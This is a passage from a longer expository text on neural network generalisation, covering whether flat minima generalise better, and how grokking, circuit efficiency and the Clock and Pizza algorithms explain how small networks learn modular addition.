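The best-known property of this kind is flatness. Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss, a point where no small change to the weights lowers it. The minimum is flat if small changes hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* traces the idea that flat minima should generalise better than sharp ones to two works of the 1990s. Both used the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the least information to state. The weights at a flat minimum need not be very precise, so they take less information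 to write down.

Researchers often measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature of the loss along one weight, so a large trace (the sum of these entries) means a sharp minimum.

Dinh and colleagues showed that one can change such measures at will without changing the function. The smallest example has two weights:

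$$f(x)=w_2\,[w_1x]_+$$

Take a single training example with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. For positive $w_1$ the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Its second derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, and with respect to $w_2$ it is $w_1^2$, so the trace is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute $[x]_+$ on every real input.

| Weights | Loss | Trace of the Hessian | Loss after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ |
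|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 | 0.5 |

By this measure the second setting is 50 times as sharp, and the same change to $w_2$ raises the loss 100 times as much. The settings (100, 0.01) and (1000, 0.001) also compute the same function, and the trace grows without limit as the series continues.

Dinh and colleagues proved this in general for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another minimum that computes the same function and has a Hessian as large as one likes. So if one such minimum generalises better than another, it has an equivalent that generalises just as well as it does and is sharper than the other. In deeper networks, one can often make many directions steep at once.

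They found a different problem with an older definition of flatness, which measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. For these networks that volume is always infinite, so every minimum counts as equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. The strip narrows as it runs outwards, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

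Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima ordinary training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They argued that flatness cannot explain why these minima generalise well without further context, such as a choice of how to parametrise the network. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the same objection would apply to training by gradient descent, which works in practice. A quantity that depends on the implementation may therefore still influence training, although it can't determine the risk of a function once training has stopped.

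### Measures that rescaling leaves alone

An obvious reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change. Adaptive sharpness, which other researchers proposed in 2021, does this by disturbing each weight in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that for small disturbances its average version is proportional to

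$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

This gives $1+1=2$ for the setting (1, 1) and $100\times0.01+0.01\times100=2$ for (10, 0.1). The measure is now the same for both settings, so Dinh and colleagues' example no longer counts against it.

Other changes to the weights besides rescaling can also leave the function unchanged. Suppose a network has two identical hidden units, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. It computes $[x]_+$, and so does the same network with outgoing weights 10 and −9. On the training example above, the sum is 1 for the first setting and 362 for the second. A network with spare units can therefore compute the same function with very different values of adaptive sharpness.

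Treating all weight settings connected by some set of symmetries as a single point gives a space called a quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some directions in which the loss stays constant come from how the weights represent the function, not from the function itself. These directions disappear in a quotient.

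Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness on such a space and proves a chain of results about it. For networks with one output that fit every training example exactly, and under some conditions on the first layer,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\Lambda^2C^2}{\rho^2}\,\mathrm{Flat}^Q$$

The left side measures how quickly the output changes as the training inputs change. On the right, $\mathrm{Flat}^Q$ is the trace of the Hessian on the quotient (smaller means flatter), $\Lambda$ measures the size of the first layer's weights, $\rho$ is the length of the shortest training input, and $C$ is a constant that links the two kinds of gradient. A bound on the risk follows if, among other things, the training inputs cover the data distribution closely enough.

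Miyagawa also shows that if stochastic gradient descent with batches of $B$ examples and step size $\eta$ is stable near a solution, then $\mathrm{Flat}^Q$ is at most $2B/\eta$. In a check on a ten-unit network, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied this bound.

In this chain, flatness affects the risk through the function, because the left side of the inequality contains no weights. A flat solution computes a smooth function, and a smooth function does well on inputs close to the training inputs. The chain is unlikely to help much with modular addition, because with the usual encoding any two different pairs are at least $\sqrt2$ apart, so no held-out pair is very close to a training pair.

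Bounds on risk sometimes combine flatness with other quantities. In PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the risk of a network whose weights contain some randomness, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that one must balance sharpness against the size of the weights. Simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone. More generally, if a theorem bounds the risk of every weight setting at once, a function's risk cannot exceed the lowest bound among its implementations, because they all have the same risk. This lowest bound is a property of the function, even though one has to search through weights to find it.

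### Flatness as evidence

Whether a network has low risk depends only on how good its outputs are. Someone who has checked the Fourier network and its lookup copy on all 12,769 pairs would learn nothing more about their risk by inspecting the weights. But if someone knows only the outputs on the 3,831 training pairs, the weights may contain evidence about the other 8,938.

Flatness could be good evidence that a network generalises well, even if it is not part of what generalisation is. Whether it is useful evidence depends on which networks learners actually return, which has to be tested by experiment. The rescaling argument shows that functions that generalise well have sharp implementations, but ordinary training may seldom find them. In the two-weight example, the weight-decay penalty is 2λ for (1, 1) and 100.01λ for (10, 0.1), so weight decay would push a learner towards (1, 1), the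 flatter implementation.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran many such experiments with adaptive sharpness. They looked for a rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower.

| Models | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers (image classifiers) trained on ImageNet | Training settings | Near zero or negative |
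| 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Training settings | Little use on ImageNet; negative on several altered sets of images |
| 50 versions of the language model BERT | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR10 | Training settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |

The BERT models had nearly the same error on ordinary test examples, but on one set of unfamiliar examples their error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Sharpness did not predict which of them would do badly. Among the ResNets, sharpness had a strong positive correlation with error within groups that used the same methods of altering the training images, but not across groups. The researchers found no consistent support for the weaker claim that the flattest models generalise well. Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate (the size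 of the training steps) than with test error, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and harms in others.

A simple model suggests why no single measure may work for every task. In a diagonal linear network, each input $x_i$ has two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the network outputs the sum of the terms $u_iv_ix_i$. The function depends only on the products $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable scaling, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the $\beta_i$, while another equals the largest absolute value. The two versions can rank functions in opposite orders. For $\beta=(1,0,0,0)$ the sum and the largest value are both 1, while for $\beta=(0.3,0.3,0.3,0.3)$ the sum is 1.2 and the largest value is 0.3. The sum is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and the largest value is better if it uses many.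 Because neither version depends on how each product is split between its two weights, both are measures of the function, and whether they predict risk depends on the task.

Later results have not settled the matter. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) report that on artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes can make a minimum sharper even when the model generalises perfectly. They conclude that flatness is not a universal proxy for generalisation and that sharpness depends partly on the function a network has to learn. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) presents a new sharpness measure that, according to its subtitle, "strongly correlates with generalization".

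The strongest recent case for flatness comes from *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025). Han and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, using half of the possible pairs, and tracked relative flatness, a measure that accounts for the size of the weights and is low for flat solutions. The measure stayed high while the networks were only memorising and dropped sharply near the point where they began to generalise. In experiments with image classifiers and language models, a penalty that pushed training away from flat solutions delayed generalisation. Han and colleagues concluded that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

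Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a problem with the quantity that they computed. Exact relative flatness is expensive to calculate, so Han and colleagues used an upper bound on it. For one example, the bound is

$$B=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big)$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the last layer, $h$ is the input to that layer and $p$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible answers. Adding the same vector to the weights for every answer raises or lowers all the scores together, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes $\|W\|$. With two answers and $h=1$, the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (10.5, 9.5) give the same probabilities, yet $B$ is 401 times as large for the second pair. Exact relative flatness does not change.

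In transformers trained on modular addition, Opazo made the bound 100 times as large without changing the probabilities beyond rounding error. In a separate test, five pairs of networks trained side by side, identical except that the bound was about 100 times as large for one network in each pair. The two networks in each pair grokked at the same step. The value of the bound alone therefore cannot determine when a network generalises.

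Adding the bound to the training objective does affect the outcome, because its gradient then helps determine the next weights. Opazo took networks trained on modular subtraction, paired each with a copy that computed the same function but had a larger value of the bound, and gave both one training step with the bound as a penalty. The two networks in each pair then disagreed on 14.8 to 21.3 per cent of their answers. Over longer runs on CIFAR10, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, and most of that drop was reversible. The results on modular addition were less clear. None of the runs that grokked with the penalty was delayed by the 3,000 steps or more that Opazo had required, but three others had still not grokked after 100,000 steps. Whether networks need exact relative flatness to generalise remains an open question.

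## Memorising and generalising solutions to modular addition

People often describe grokking, the late jump in held-out accuracy, as a switch from a lookup table to an algorithm. At first, this seems to be good evidence that implementation matters. Kolchinsky would be wrong if the switch left the function unchanged.

### The first experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to fill in blanks in tables like the modulus-5 table above. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

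Their best-known run used division modulo 97, not addition. Dividing 3 by 4 modulo 5, for example, gives 2, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The training set was half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The loss on held-out pairs rose for most of the first 100,000 steps.

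The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries took 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise for every one per cent of data removed. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training method. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. They only memorised the table for $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, even when trained on 95 per cent of its entries.

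### How a trained network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out which algorithm a network was using after it had grokked. Their set-up is easy to confuse with the earlier one:

| | Power and colleagues, best-known run | Nanda and colleagues, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 |
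| Share of the table used for training | 50% | 30% |
| Network | Two-layer transformer | One-layer transformer |
| Weight decay | None | Yes |
| Network has memorised the training pairs | Before 1,000 steps | By about 1,400 steps |
| Network answers held-out pairs correctly | Close to 1,000,000 steps | After about 10,000 steps |

The network used the Fourier algorithm. Let $p$ be the modulus, choose a whole number $k$, called a frequency, and write $\omega=2\pi k/p$. The algorithm represents a number $a$ by the angle $\omega a$, where $2\pi$ is a full turn. The network's first weights store the cosine and sine of this angle for every number. Its middle layers then combine the values for $a$ and $b$ using two identities from school trigonometry:

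$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b))=\sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)+\cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The last weights store the cosine and sine of $\omega c$ for every candidate answer $c$. A third identity turns these into a score:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)=\cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c)+\sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

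If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. When $p$ is prime, every other candidate scores less.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. With frequency 1, each unit is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives

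$$(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)=-0.22$$

and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the angle for 2. The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Frequencies used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Lead of 2 over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
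| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Each frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but only by 0.38. The lead widens when the network adds the scores from several frequencies, because the wrong answers that score closest to 2 differ from one frequency to another. Tripling the scores for frequency 1 would raise the lead only to 1.13.

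With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.0015 more than the best wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.59, a lead of about 2.41.

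The evidence that the network really works this way is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's own scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. Inside the network, 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Four more networks that differed only in their random seed used the same algorithm with other sets of three or four frequencies. Such networks can give the same answers on every pair, but not the same scores. (Later researchers found that networks can also combine the angles in different ways, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.)

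### Three phases of training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They broke the scores on all 12,769 pairs into waves of different frequencies and computed two losses. They calculated the restricted loss using only the parts of the scores that belong to the five frequencies, plus a constant. This loss falls as the Fourier algorithm develops. They calculated the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies from the scores. This loss rises as the network comes to rely on the Fourier algorithm for answers it had previously memorised.

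These measures divide the main run into three phases. During memorisation, up to about step 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its examples without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and held-out pairs barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. During cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000, the held-out loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank faster. The jump in accuracy thus came after the network had formed the Fourier algorithm, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

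The restricted and excluded losses depend only on the network's scores, so a full lookup table that copied those scores at step 5,000 would have the same values for both. The function from inputs to scores was therefore changing throughout circuit formation, even while its accuracy stayed flat. The progress that Nanda and colleagues call hidden was hidden only from someone who looked at accuracy or average loss. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights, which does depend on the implementation.

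### Grokking changes the function

The network answers essentially all of its 3,831 training pairs correctly at both step 1,400 and step 14,000. It gets most of the other 8,938 pairs wrong at step 1,400 and nearly all of them right at step 14,000. It therefore computes two different functions at these steps, out of the $113^{8938}$ that fit the training answers. The two functions give the same answers on the training pairs, though their scores there may differ, and they have different risks because their answers differ on other pairs.

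The memorised solution that comes before grokking gives wrong answers for most of the held-out pairs, so it computes a different function from the solution that generalises. Grokking therefore does not count against Kolchinsky's claim. For the same reason, the memorised solution is not the full lookup table in his example.

Grokking raises Furman's question of how a learner selects a function. With the same architecture, data and optimiser, training for longer produces a much better function. Something keeps moving the weights after the network gets all the training answers right, and it moves them towards modular addition rather than the other functions that fit the training data.

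### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that training comes to favour the function that generalises because its implementation needs smaller weights. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce the training loss by raising the scores of the right answers. The easiest way to do this is with larger weights, but weight decay favours smaller ones. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

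If a network contains a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Held-out accuracy rises late if the generalising circuit also takes longer to develop.

They tested the logic in a simulation with two circuits of adjustable strength. A circuit needs the norm $P s^{1/1.2}$ to give the right answer a score of $s$, where $P$ is 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. The weight-decay penalty is 0.0025 times the squared norm. Here is what a score of 10 costs if one circuit has to produce it alone and the other 112 answers score 0:

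| | Norm | Training loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising circuit | 6.8 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Memorising circuit | 13.6 | 0.005 | 0.464 | 0.47 |

The two circuits fit the training data equally well, but the memorising one is about a quarter as efficient overall. The simulation by Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking. The held-out loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit the less efficient one, and the delay before generalisation disappeared when they let both circuits develop equally fast.

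Both circuits in this simulation are lookup tables. The "generalising" one also stores right answers for the held-out inputs, and the researchers assigned it a high efficiency. The mechanism therefore doesn't require the generalising circuit to follow a rule. In a real network, a rule matters because it lets the network produce many right answers efficiently. Efficiency is a property of the implementation, and on this account it affects generalisation by determining which function the network learns.

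### Critical dataset size and ungrokking

A memorising circuit has to store more for almost every new example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly already handles them all. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, while the efficiency of generalising stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Training should favour memorising below that size and generalising above it.

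To check this on addition modulo 113, they needed networks that only memorised or only generalised. They forced some networks to memorise by training them on random labels. They trained others on large parts of the table and confirmed that more than 95 per cent of the size of their scores came from the waves that the Fourier algorithm uses. As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm for the same score as the training set grew, and the generalising ones did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, though, and the most efficient memorising networks beat some of the generalising ones.

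The theory also implied that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they added perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it, which the networks already answered correctly. If that part was small enough, held-out accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they called ungrokking. The size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this too, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which has the smaller penalty.

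Ungrokking is stronger evidence than ordinary grokking that the size of the weights an implementation needs can determine which function a learner ends up computing. The network starts out adding every pair correctly, and the reduced training set is consistent with addition. Further training still replaces addition with another function, because that function fits the few remaining examples with smaller weights.

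Near the critical size, a network might settle into a mixture of the two circuits. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with intermediate held-out accuracy, 83 per cent in one example, which they called semi-grokking. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. Semi-grokking was the weakest of their confirmed predictions because it was possible under the theory but not required by it.

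The researchers also call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". A network that started from random weights reached a held-out accuracy of about 70 per cent with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The result therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

### Grokking without weight decay

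The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but the best-known run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency that favours the generalising circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents the competition between circuits as an explanation of grokking.

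The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the modular addition table never grokked without regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors explain much of the conflict. Once a network gets every training answer right, gradient descent mostly scales up all its scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Computing the loss involves summing the exponentiated scores, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 still gives 1. When the right answer's score leads by more than about 16, the other terms disappear from the sum, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the right answer's score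 no longer contributes to the gradient. If this happens on enough examples, the network stops improving before it has generalised.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 without weight decay, then grokked, although it had stayed at chance level with the ordinary loss. Its weight norm rose substantially while it grokked. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, and efficiency under weight decay can explain at most part of it. In another experiment, they removed from each training step the component that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without the long delay.

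They also replaced the usual encoding of each number, a single 1 among zeros, with a random code of 14 binary digits. Training and held-out accuracy then rose together. The task was still addition modulo 113, so the task alone cannot explain why held-out accuracy lags behind training accuracy with the usual encoding.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the size of the weights, without mentioning circuits. In their account, training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but held-out loss is low only in a middle range, so a network whose weights start too large fits its training examples first and generalises later. Liu et al. used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like tasks.

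Several papers that Prieto and colleagues discuss connect grokking to a change from "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values, to training that builds new internal features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. The delay can evidently occur in models that have nothing like a Fourier circuit. A delayed jump in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a network has changed algorithms, and Nanda and colleagues had to inspect the scores and weights to show this.

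### Structure that the answers do not show

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026), a preprint from March 2026, claims that the algorithm can be present in a network that never groks. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs on addition modulo 97, using 30 per cent of the 9,409 pairs, and gave some of the networks wrong labels for up to 30 per cent of their examples. The networks with correct labels grokked, while those with the most wrong labels ended with a held-out accuracy of 0.40 per cent.

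A hidden unit in such a network has one incoming weight for each possible first number, one for each possible second number, and one outgoing weight for each possible answer. Swaroop found that in most units of the networks that grokked, each of these three lists of weights forms a wave, and that all three waves have the same frequency. The incoming waves are nearly square, jumping between a high and a low value. Each wave also has a phase, which says where along the list it peaks, and the phases follow a rule:

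$$\phi_{\text{out}}=\phi_a+\phi_b$$

This rule is what makes the units add. A single unit is a very crude adder. But if many units follow the rule and their incoming phases vary at random, then for square incoming waves and cosine outgoing waves, a unit of frequency $k$ contributes on average

$$\frac{2}{\pi^2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

to the score of answer $c$. Apart from the constant in front, this is the score of the Fourier algorithm, and the errors of individual units tend to cancel.

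Swaroop then rebuilt each trained network from these waves. For every unit, he measured the frequency of the first list of weights and the phases of all three lists, then replaced the weights with perfect waves of that frequency and those phases. He did this both when the network had just memorised its examples and at the end of training.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy of the trained network (%) | Accuracy when rebuilt from its final weights (%) | Accuracy when rebuilt from its weights at memorisation (%) |
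|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 | 99.9 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 98.5 | 78.0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 95.8 | 67.6 |

All these figures are for held-out pairs. Random guessing would get about 1.03 per cent of them right, so the noisiest networks did worse than chance. A likely reason is that every answer occurs exactly once in each row and column of an addition table. Correctly labelled training pairs in the same row or column as a held-out pair therefore never have its answer, and a network that relies on them will tend to avoid the right answer.

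### How much the reconstruction supplies

The reconstruction supplies much of the adder that scores 95.8 per cent, so the figure does not show that a nearly perfect adder was already inside the original network, which almost always gets the answer wrong. The reconstruction replaces irregular weights with perfect waves, gives all three lists in each unit the same frequency, makes every unit equally strong and sets the biases to zero. These changes also delete whatever the network had memorised.

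For comparison, Swaroop built networks of the same size without any training, using perfect waves, random incoming phases and the phase rule. They scored 98.5 per cent, while the networks rebuilt from the noisiest weights scored 95.8 per cent. Given the waves, the phase rule is therefore enough for addition, and the exact phases hardly matter.

However, the phase rule must come from the trained weights. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 97. The 95.8 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of how closely the trained network's phases follow the rule. They follow it closely even when 30 per cent of the labels are wrong.

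The evidence is weaker at the moment of memorisation. When Swaroop kept the network's learned strengths and biases, the rebuilt network's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 55.2 per cent. At the end of training, keeping them made little difference, and the noisiest networks still reached 95.1 per cent when rebuilt. In a smaller set of runs, no ReLU unit at memorisation passed his threshold for being clearly wave-like. Only about 16 per cent of units had the same dominant frequency in all three lists, so the reconstruction had to impose a common frequency on the others. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was "already there". It would be safer to say that parts of the algorithm were there, since the network still had to align its frequencies, even out the strengths of its units and remove what it had memorised.

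The procedure can also miss an algorithm that works. Swaroop trained networks with tanh units that answered 99.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but the rebuilt networks answered only 0.8 per cent correctly. The trained networks' phases follow a slightly different rule, in which the outgoing phase can be off by half a turn. A low score after rebuilding therefore shows only that a network lacks the rule the procedure tests for, and the network may still use another rule for addition.

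This suggests a limited meaning for the claim that an implementation contains a rule its function does not express. The claim would mean that a fixed procedure can turn the weights into a network that follows the rule, without using the held-out answers, and that the same procedure fails on weights without the relevant structure. Without the second condition, every network would count as containing addition, because a procedure could ignore the weights and always return a correct adder.

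In this sense, containing a rule is a property of the implementation. A full lookup table that copied the scores of one of the noisy networks would have the same held-out error of 99.6 per cent, but its incoming weights would have no dominant frequency for the procedure to find. The rebuilt network is accurate because it computes a different function from the original network, whose risk does not fall when the rule is found.

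The rule may still be present in the function if "function" means the mapping from inputs to scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in their network's scores, the accuracy of these filtered scores improved well before that of the network's ordinary answers. Once they knew the frequencies, this calculation did not use the weights. Swaroop read the phases from the weights, so his results do not show whether someone with only the noisy networks' scores could also recover the rule.

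## Different algorithms that give the same answers

Two networks that have learned modular addition perfectly may combine the angles that represent the numbers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures that give the same answer for every pair of numbers. If training has stopped, any difference between two such networks is either in their functions, at a finer level than the answers, or in their implementation alone.

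### The Clock and the Pizza

The Clock and the Pizza both place each number on a circle, as the Fourier algorithm does. The Clock is Zhong and colleagues' name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, and it adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which usually lies inside the circle, and uses its direction from the centre to work out the answer.

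In the earlier example with modulus 5, the Clock adds the angles for 3 and 4, which are 216 and 288 degrees, to get 504. The Pizza doubles the angle of their midpoint, 252 degrees, which also gives 504. For some pairs, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from half the sum of the angles, but doubling turns the extra half turn into a full turn, which doesn't change the answer.

In general, with modulus $p$ and frequency $k$, the midpoint is

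$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\Big)$$

A network can double the angle of this point using only absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is never more than about 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$. ReLUs compute absolute values easily, since $|z|=[z]_+ + [-z]_+$. The Clock has to multiply one number's cosine or sine by the other's, and a transformer can use its attention mechanism for this. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ are then, at least approximately,

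$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It multiplies the scores of all the candidates equally, so it does not change which one scores highest unless it is zero. But it does change the margin. With modulus 113 and frequency 1:

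| $a-b$ | Extra factor | Lead of the right answer, Clock | Lead of the right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00155 | 0.00155 |
| 28 | 0.71 | 0.00155 | 0.00110 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.00155 | 0.00028 |
| 56 | 0.014 | 0.00155 | 0.00002 |

The Pizza's lead is about 72 times smaller when the numbers differ by 56 than when they are equal. With an odd modulus the lead is never zero, but on an ordinary clock face it can be. For example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, although the two sums have different answers. Even with an odd modulus, a small error elsewhere in the network could change the answer for two numbers that are nearly opposite. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

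### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In a transformer, attention normally controls how much information moves between positions, depending on the input. They made this amount constant in Model A and let it vary as usual in Model B. Both models learned to add perfectly, but they differed on several measures.

| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
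|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three largest circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the network's internal code for $a$ and in its code for $b$. The two responses match in the Pizza, which averages the codes, but generally not in the Clock. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its overall variation. It is low for the Pizza because the extra factor depends on that difference.

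The researchers also cut the models' codes down to a single circle. Model A then got only 32.8 per cent of answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, which is consistent with the Pizza formula. That formula accounted for about 99.2 per cent of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75.5 per cent. Model A also had three extra circles that worked best for the pairs its main circles handled worst. These alone got only 16.7 per cent of answers right, so they played little part in the final predictions.

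Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention to find out what determines which procedure a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. Some networks may combine the two procedures, and many used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

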